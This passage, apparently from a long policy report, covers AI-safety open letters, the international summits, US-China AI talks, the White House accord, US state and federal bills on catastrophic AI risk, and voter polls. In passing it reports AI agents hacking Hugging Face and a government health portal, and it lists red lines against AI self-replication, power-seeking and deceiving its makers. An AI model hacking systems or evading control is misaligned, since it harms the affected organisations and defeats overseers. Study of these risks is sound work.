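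The July letter's signatories asked a government to do what they said their companies couldn't do alone. If the government agreed, it could impose terms that the companies would never have volunteered for, and a coalition would no longer need the companies' consent. Unions and churches can pressure legislators at least as well as AI executives can. But legislators would still need engineers to design the tools and judge whether they worked, and most with the relevant experience work for the companies.

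### The ethicists who refused

Some of the best-known AI ethicists rejected the early declarations. In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of large language models. The pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper in support. The four issued a formal response within days, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

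They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these ideas. They attributed the harms to companies already using automated systems, and thought regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

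The ethicists refused to sign the pause letter because of its reasons, although they shared some of its policies. Unlike Sunstein's judges, signatories had to endorse the letter's theory too. The one-sentence statement that followed in May suited these critics even less, because it kept the emphasis on extinction and dropped the policies they liked. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, but signatories endorsed only the sentence. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be more hype.

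It also mattered who was behind the declarations. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Musk founded xAI within months of signing the call for a pause. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and has long criticized the power of technology companies, said in June 2023 that the executives warning about AI could pause it themselves if they wanted to.

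Whittaker signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026, although it includes the ban on superintelligence. The declaration also covered monopolies, privacy and liability, and its organizers had kept Altman and Musk out. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher known for work on the ethical and social risks of language models, signed "Pacing the Frontier". She commented that a mindless race, with no assurance that the technology serves the public interest, keeps society from introducing AI deliberately.

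These two signatures don't show a general reconciliation. The organizers did not name any of the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors among the declaration's endorsers, and the old complaint persists. In 2025 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wrote that the dominant discussion of AI safety mainly serves technology institutions and rich countries. It added that abstract future scenarios often crowd out the harms that marginalized communities suffer now, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Whittaker's case suggests that such critics might join if the text includes their concerns and the companies have no part in writing it. But a coalition that keeps the companies out of the drafting gives up the main advantage of a thin goal.

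### One message or many

The organizers of these campaigns disagree about what to do next. Transformer interviewed several of them after a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for a group called Humans First, thinks talk of extinction will never draw large street protests. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and he blames problems in all four areas on the same unaccountable billionaire investors and executives. He argues that Congress will pass some law on AI in any case, and that the constituencies that show up will shape it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is himself mainly worried about extinction, but says campaigners must take "side roads" to reach that subject. Akshyae Singh, who trains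 people to make videos about AI safety, grew up in India and doubts that a movement in which people like him have no voice will find solutions that benefit them.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that took up every issue would become an "omnicause". Its leaders might then give up existential risk first in a negotiation, because other issues rally larger crowds. He also doubts that popular demands, such as a halt to new data centers, make good policy. He thinks the safety community's main assets are its credibility with experts and the public's general support for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

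Some events support his caution. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Transformer draws a different lesson from an attack on Altman's house in April 2026, arguing that organized politics gives angry people a better alternative to violence.

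The Pro-Human AI Declaration only partly answers Leicht. It adds dozens of popular demands and still puts the ban on superintelligence under its first heading, but nobody has to choose among demands in a declaration. In Congress, a majority might adopt labels for chatbots and protections for children, drop the ban, and claim to have dealt with AI. Safety advocates would then have lent their credibility to a law that omitted their main concern. A single-issue campaign could avoid this, but it might not produce a law at all.

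Yudkowsky and Soares take a position between McCoy's and Leicht's. Unlike Leicht, they want a mass movement, but they want it to focus only on superintelligence. Soares has toured with their book and spoke at the San Francisco protest, and both met Bernie Sanders in February. Some researchers who share their priorities worry that talk of present harms would leave audiences picturing a better chatbot instead of a system that could outmaneuver governments. These researchers want drastic policies, such as an international halt, which officials are unlikely to adopt unless they understand the reasons for them.

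By late 2026 the argument had extended to party politics. Many safety advocates avoid partisan groups because they fear that if one party adopts the cause, the other will reject it. The blog post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) replies that this doesn't happen when a cause is already popular. It says President Trump retreated on tariffs and on what it calls the occupation of Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. It also says that when Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wing social media users said they disliked him but agreed. The post argues that Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause, and that he will resist anything he expects to hurt the stock market. It concludes that campaigners need the largest audiences they can reach, many of which are partisan, and recommends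 funding right-wing groups too.

The argument is plausible, but a few examples can't establish it. Tariffs and immigration divided the parties long before Trump's retreats, so they don't show what happens to an issue that hasn't yet divided them. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. Republican and Democratic voters once held fairly similar views on it, and those views diverged widely after it became a Democratic cause, though the fossil-fuel industry's campaigning also played a part.

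Campaigners can follow different strategies. Employees of AI companies could make a narrow request to the White House in the same year that unions and churches made 33 demands, and anyone could support both. Difficulty would arise if a government offered to grant the narrow request on the condition that the broader coalition drop its other demands.

### What a signature proves

A genuine signature shows at least that someone was willing to put their name on a text. The March 2023 letter first appeared with fake signatures, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety checked the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact.

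Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated the share of each company's staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by dividing its number of signatories by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid to sign it or never seen it. Fear probably played some part, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, stayed anonymous. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate than staff overall, so the letter may reflect the views of the companies' leading scientists more than those of their whole workforce.

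Signatures can still change what people do by changing what they expect of one another. Creating common knowledge is a stated aim of both the 2023 and the 2025 statements. Common knowledge exists when everyone knows that others share a view, knows that the others know this, and so on. In a comment on the July letter, Jeff Klingner of Google said that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States, China and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down.

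Whether he is right depends on what each company wants. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 2, each prefers to slow down as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A letter that raised both companies' confidence above that level could end the race without any enforcement. But if racing alone is worth 4, each does better to race whatever the other does, and common knowledge doesn't help. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the companies' situation. The signatories asked for governance tools as well as publicizing their views, which implied that they didn't expect common knowledge to be enough.

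A declaration's effect on governments is even harder to isolate. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed "Pacing the Frontier" a week after it appeared, but in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he first mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked real organizations. Those incidents might have moved him without any letter. The same doubt applies to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. One reader of Mowshowitz's post compared the letter to the petition against nuclear weapons by physicists who had little influence despite having built them. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act.

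Signatures are even weaker evidence of how the signatories will behave. At least six people signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2026 letter: Amodei, Schulman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song. In the three years between, they all worked on advanced AI or its safety, and Dragan and Song moved from university posts to senior jobs at Google and Meta. They may have thought they could make AI safer from inside a company. Nothing they had signed required them to act differently, because neither text includes a specific request for signatories to do or stop doing anything.

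## What governments and AI companies did after agreeing on catastrophic risk

Unlike the signatories of an open letter, governments can turn a shared goal into law. Since 2023 they have addressed catastrophic risk from AI at international summits, in talks between the United States and China, and in an accord with AI companies, but none of the resulting texts is legally binding. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that bind companies, and American politicians have been arguing since 2025 over whether Congress should override the state laws.

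### Four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, at the first global summit on AI safety. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but the governments agreed only to study the risks together and to each write their own policies, which could differ.

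The agreement left nearly every choice to national governments. The summit started work on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test new models before release.

Later hosts added more subjects, and the membership changed each time.

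| Summit | Main subjects | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, energy, market concentration | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and shared benefits | Signed | Signed |

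In Seoul, ministers began to discuss specific thresholds, such as the point at which a model's help with chemical or biological weapons would become a severe risk. In Paris, around 60 governments and international bodies endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that focused much less on catastrophe. The United States refused to sign. Vice President Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, but because it thought the statement was too vague about global governance and included too little on national security.

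The Paris summit is weak evidence for thin goals. Its text covered more subjects and lost two important signatories, but the American government had changed three weeks earlier, and the new one might well have refused to sign the Bletchley text too. The New Delhi declaration is a counterexample to the case for thin goals. It was about sharing the benefits of AI, which a thin goal leaves out, and more than 80 governments endorsed it, including the American and Chinese ones. They could do so easily because it listed only voluntary initiatives. At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

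The number of subjects a text covered doesn't explain who signed it. Governments accepted both narrow and broad texts when the texts required little, much as treaty researchers would expect from shallow agreements.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most demanding promises of the summit series. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

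Each company set its own level, though, and nobody could penalize one that broke its commitments. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model some weeks before publishing detailed safety information. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. The commitments named no one to decide who was right, so the company's own interpretation prevailed.

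The promises still proved useful later. Companies that had voluntarily written safety frameworks could hardly claim that writing one was impossible, and in 2025 California's legislature made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. This is a small example of a weak agreement growing into something firmer, as defenders of a truce hope, but it happened because a legislature stepped in rather than because the companies came to trust one another.

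### Scientists on both sides

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more specific limits than their governments have. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have issued joint statements since October 2023. They proposed five red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers about its abilities.

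In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to set up domestic authorities that could register advanced models and respond to emergencies. They also asked for research on ways to verify that other countries were keeping to the limits. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

These statements suggest that fear of catastrophe doesn't depend on a Western outlook. They also show that a list of catastrophes can leave out a lot. The Beijing red line on power applies to an AI system that seeks influence for itself. It might not cover a system that faithfully helped its owner take over a country, and none of the five red lines restricts who may own such a system.

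The red lines also don't settle how fast to build AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, prominent Chinese experts favored working with the United States on safety but opposed Amodei's and Altman's calls to slow down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. He didn't think powerful people with their own interests should set the pace.

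The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. So the Chinese experts weren't dismissing the danger that worried the American executives, but they disagreed about the remedy. A slowdown led by the leading companies would also affect who stayed ahead.

### Why governments stalled

In March 2026, the British policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which argues that governments foresaw the danger well enough but have strong reasons not to act together. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international agreement that would constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and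 training processes. Many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for technology, and would rather secure access to AI than restrict it.

If that is right, better drafting won't help. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. But the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and they think the results of a crisis depend on what governments have prepared. So they recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, and giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to emergencies.

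This account fits the summits better than the idea that negotiators haven't yet found a text that asks little enough for everyone to agree. The United States and China both endorsed the warning at Bletchley, but neither has accepted outside inspection. California, however, passed its law without waiting for a disaster, so the deadlock is less complete within countries than between them.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the theory on a small scale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that one of them had breached a government health data portal. Within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues would predict this sequence, but nobody has shown that the hacks caused the agreement, and a reporting channel is far short of a treaty.

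### Two accounts of one dialogue

American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September 2026 alongside their trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. President Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints passages from both accounts together.

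The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the Chinese text calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical. Under both, the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing said it would take place in November.

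Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and said that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but didn't say it had adopted it. Each government could use its own term without harm as long as both mean the same thing, but the word "incident" may cause more trouble. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

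Several other parts of the channel are missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Until they agree on a threshold, each government will decide for itself which of its companies' accidents to report to the other.

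The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every significant military operation. Neither government put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's summary mentioned preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but not any limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent did not explain whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

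In about the third week of November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that US and Chinese officials had confirmed a session of their separate exchange for the 27th, after a first round in September led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed.

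Meanwhile, the United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, but he still thought talking could build confidence.

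To be useful, an emergency channel needs only the limited agreement that supporters of a thin goal recommend. The two governments don't have to agree on who should lead in AI, or on how to use it, to warn each other that an agent has escaped. But China would learn of an accident through the channel only after it had happened, and the channel wouldn't give China any say over whether an American company should have taken the risk.

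### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington summit, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

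- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and will make sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside will check it as well.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

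The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. Most of these commitments are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and outside auditors could discover problems that a company would rather not know about. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can choose an evaluator it likes and agree with it on what to test. The accord created no legal duties, so courts can't enforce it and regulators can't fine companies for ignoring it.

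The six signatories didn't include Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence team, or Amazon. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did any union, consumer group or foreign government. If the six companies write the industry's standards at their meetings, everyone else will have to live with rules they had no part in making.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. The accord aims for each company to ensure that its technology "behaves as intended". This goal is almost as thin as possible, because the intentions are the company's own. If a model secretly served one executive and the rest of the company hadn't intended that, it would violate the accord, and an audit might catch it. But a model would be behaving as intended if it helped the whole company dominate its customers or its government.

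The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology developed, and several legislatures had already begun to do so.

### Catastrophe as a number

Legislators who want to prevent a catastrophe have to define it precisely enough for a court to apply. Three American texts show how. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft Great American AI Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarizes.

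| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Or damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| How the model contributes | Helps with a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control | Helps with a weapon of mass destruction, or commits what would be a crime without meaningful human intervention | Helps with a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight |
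| Outside audits | No | No | Every six months |

The definitions are very similar, even though people disagree a lot about what "catastrophe" means. Legislators could agree on them because each lists events that nobody defends. They didn't have to decide how likely extinction is, because a law against helping to kill 50 people also covers anything that might kill everyone.

All three also leave out seizures of power in which nobody is hurt, and harms that build up slowly. Suppose a hospital chain's model wrongly refuses treatment to thousands of patients, and 200 of them die over two years. This would not be a catastrophe under California's SB 53, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident and the model neither built a weapon nor escaped control.

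The duties attached to these definitions are modest. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so the company still decides that but must explain its decision publicly. Legislators also added one item about benefits, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the bill still passed.

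New York's legislature tried to take the decision about releasing dangerous models away from the companies. The first version of its act prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to drop this prohibition and bring the rest closer to California's law. Everyone involved could oppose catastrophe, but they found it much harder to agree that a regulator or a court could block a model's release.

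A similar effort in Utah was even less successful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to report incidents and publish safety plans, along with child protection plans if children were likely to use their chatbots. A Utah House committee approved it unanimously. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which never passed the Senate. Seven months later, the same administration signed an accord with companies that included several similar promises. The administration evidently objected to who would make the rules, and perhaps to their being compulsory, more than to the aim of preventing disasters.

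### The vote of 99 to 1

The administration's opposition to Fiefia's bill was part of a larger fight over preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did seventeen Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions, musicians who wanted to protect their voices from imitation, AI safety advocates and Steve Bannon. Their reasons were very different, but each wanted to keep an existing state law or hoped to see a new one passed.

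The moratorium's supporters tried to split its opponents. Senator Ted Cruz offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who cared most about children and musicians, a five-year version that exempted laws protecting both. She accepted, but the exempted laws still couldn't place an undue burden on AI, and the groups she wanted to help told her that this condition would make the exemptions useless. Within about a day she withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate approved her proposal by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

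The coalition was weaker than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and many senators may have been unwilling to delay a large budget bill over it. But the coalition held together when one part of it received a separate offer, and its members hadn't needed to agree on why AI was dangerous. They had agreed to protect the power of the states, which is the kind of particular practice that Sunstein thought people could defend for different reasons. This goal was not thin in the sense usual in this debate, because it included a position on who should decide.

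Their opponents tried again by other means. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Only Congress could settle the matter, and to do that it would have to give some people a reason to change sides.

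### An offer to the safety advocates

The draft Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026, contained such an offer. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, who would have full access to their records, staff and systems. A company that didn't comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft also included $300 million over three years for the federal office that tests AI models.

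In exchange, for three years states couldn't regulate how companies develop AI. They could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws to it. The federal audits and the freeze on state laws would expire together unless Congress renewed them.

For someone who cares only about catastrophe, this was a fairly good deal, because neither California nor New York required outside audits and no state could set rules for the whole country. A strict believer in maxipok would accept the draft if it made catastrophe even slightly less likely, whatever happened to the laws her allies cared about. The large developers would get one set of rules instead of many, and their smaller competitors would escape state rules on development without taking on the federal duties.

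People who rely on states to act before harm occurs would lose out. For example, a state could still punish an employer whose AI system discriminated against women, but it probably couldn't require the developer to test for discrimination while building the system. Parents, workers and musicians would keep many of the laws on the use of AI, but they could no longer seek state laws on how it is developed. State legislators would lose this power for three years, which might be the most important in the technology's history.

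Most of the coalition opposed the plan. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, said that her members would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI, but not if it kept states from acting. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the freeze a generational mistake. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports both statements. Another safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although Trahan and two of the draft's other early backers were Democrats. By mid-June, 203 state lawmakers from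 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze.

Safety advocates may be loyal allies, but they also had reasons of their own to refuse the draft. States had passed the only American laws on catastrophic AI risk, and the federal audits would lapse after three years. An advocate who cared only about extinction could have rejected the draft because she expected California to do better. Nobody has yet put the advocates' loyalty to a harder test by offering them something they badly want and can't get from any state, such as a federal power to halt the training of a dangerous model, in return for a permanent end to state laws on chatbots and hiring.

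There are also signs that some opponents of broad preemption might accept federal control of catastrophic risks. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). This division makes practical sense because a pandemic could spread beyond Utah. But it would also separate the issues that hold the coalition together. If Congress dealt with catastrophic risks first, safety advocates would have less reason to help the coalition's other members.

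Blackburn has tried to keep the subjects in one package. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, her March 2026 proposal would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and includes bills to protect children online and to make AI companies liable for copying someone's voice or face without permission. It also includes audits for political bias, which would please some conservatives and probably put off many Democrats.

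### From a freeze to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July 2026 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from placing new obligations on them for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations that praised the bill. Keith reports that Fiefia, however, criticized its three-year preemption provision, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" and saying the provision could keep states from responding to new risks.

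The narrower bill would shift the burden from unions, parents and privacy groups to safety advocates. The first three groups would keep most of what they had, but safety advocates could no longer get stronger rules on catastrophic risk from a state. Fiefia's Utah bill, for example, consisted mainly of duties that the narrower bill would bar states from imposing.

The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. The new version would also require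 audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

As of early December 2026, neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. The new Congress meets in January, and the Republican president can veto whatever it passes.

Floor preemption would remove most of the conflict inside the coalition, because no member would have to give up a state law to get a federal one. Companies would bear the burden, since state laws could still differ. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues for one consistent national standard and says that differing state laws hurt smaller businesses most. His group's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue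 from an assumed increase in AI use.

A federal floor also leaves open who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For example, the federal law might require two audits a year for catastrophic risk, while a state requires one audit a year that also covers discrimination. If Congress doesn't name a regulator to compare them, companies will probably ask the courts to do it, one state law at a time.

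## Surveys and experiments on which goals people will share

Voters elect the legislators who write laws on AI, so a coalition that wants such laws needs to know which goals voters share. Surveys can show whether preventing catastrophe has more support than protecting jobs or limiting corporate power, provided the same people answer questions about each goal. Experiments can show whether arguing for one goal weakens support for another.

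### One poll with both kinds of goal

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, reports an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points. Respondents rated principles from the declaration one at a time, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the exact questions and answers. These nine cover both catastrophe and thicker aims:

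| Principle | Strongly agree | Agree in total | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | 69% | 83% | 14% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI | 66% | 77% | 13% |
| Executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for banned AI aimed at children | 61% | 77% | 12% |
| Developers should be legally liable for defects and poor safety controls | 52% | 73% | 16% |
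| AI must not irreversibly reduce people's control over their future | 54% | 72% | 21% |
| Society must avoid AI monopolies that concentrate power | 49% | 69% | 24% |
| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Society should share the benefits of AI broadly | 41% | 67% | 25% |
| Major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support | 40% | 66% | 24% |

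The shutdown rule is the most popular of the nine proposals, but about two thirds of voters or more accept each of the aims that go beyond avoiding catastrophe. The ban on superintelligence has no more support than the rule against monopolies, and less than criminal penalties for executives.

The goals differ more in how strongly voters agree with them. Only 41% strongly agree that society should share the benefits of AI, compared with 69% for the shutdown rule. A legislator who had to drop one of these demands to pass a bill would probably anger fewer people by dropping shared benefits. This fits the critics' fear that negotiators will drop questions of power and benefit first when negotiations get hard.

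The institute also asked voters to choose between opposing statements. In one pair, 77% preferred keeping AI under human control, with a dependable off-switch, and 11% preferred giving it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. In another, 80% chose a statement that combined human control with limits on concentrated power, child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, while 10% chose one that favored fast progress and light regulation. That combination had the support of 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

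Yudkowsky and Soares expect a coalition to lose members with each extra demand, but the package of demands did at least as well as the demand for human control alone. A voter who disliked several parts of the package could still have chosen it, because the only alternative offered was light regulation. People deciding whether to join a campaign can also choose not to take part.

The sponsor wants these policies, and it worded some of the principles so that almost nobody could object. Even so, 8% of respondents strongly disagreed that companies must not exploit children, while only 1% strongly disagreed with the shutdown rule. Some respondents had probably stopped reading carefully by the 35th question, since it is unlikely that 8% of voters favor exploiting children. Small differences between early and late questions therefore mean little.

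### Likely dangers and important ones

Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have found similar support for human control. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both goals. They differed more on others. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

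A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post by the research company Ipsos, also from October, gives a very different impression. Ipsos asked how great a risk AI posed of causing various harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports these shares of Americans who saw a high risk:

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the loss of many jobs
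- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

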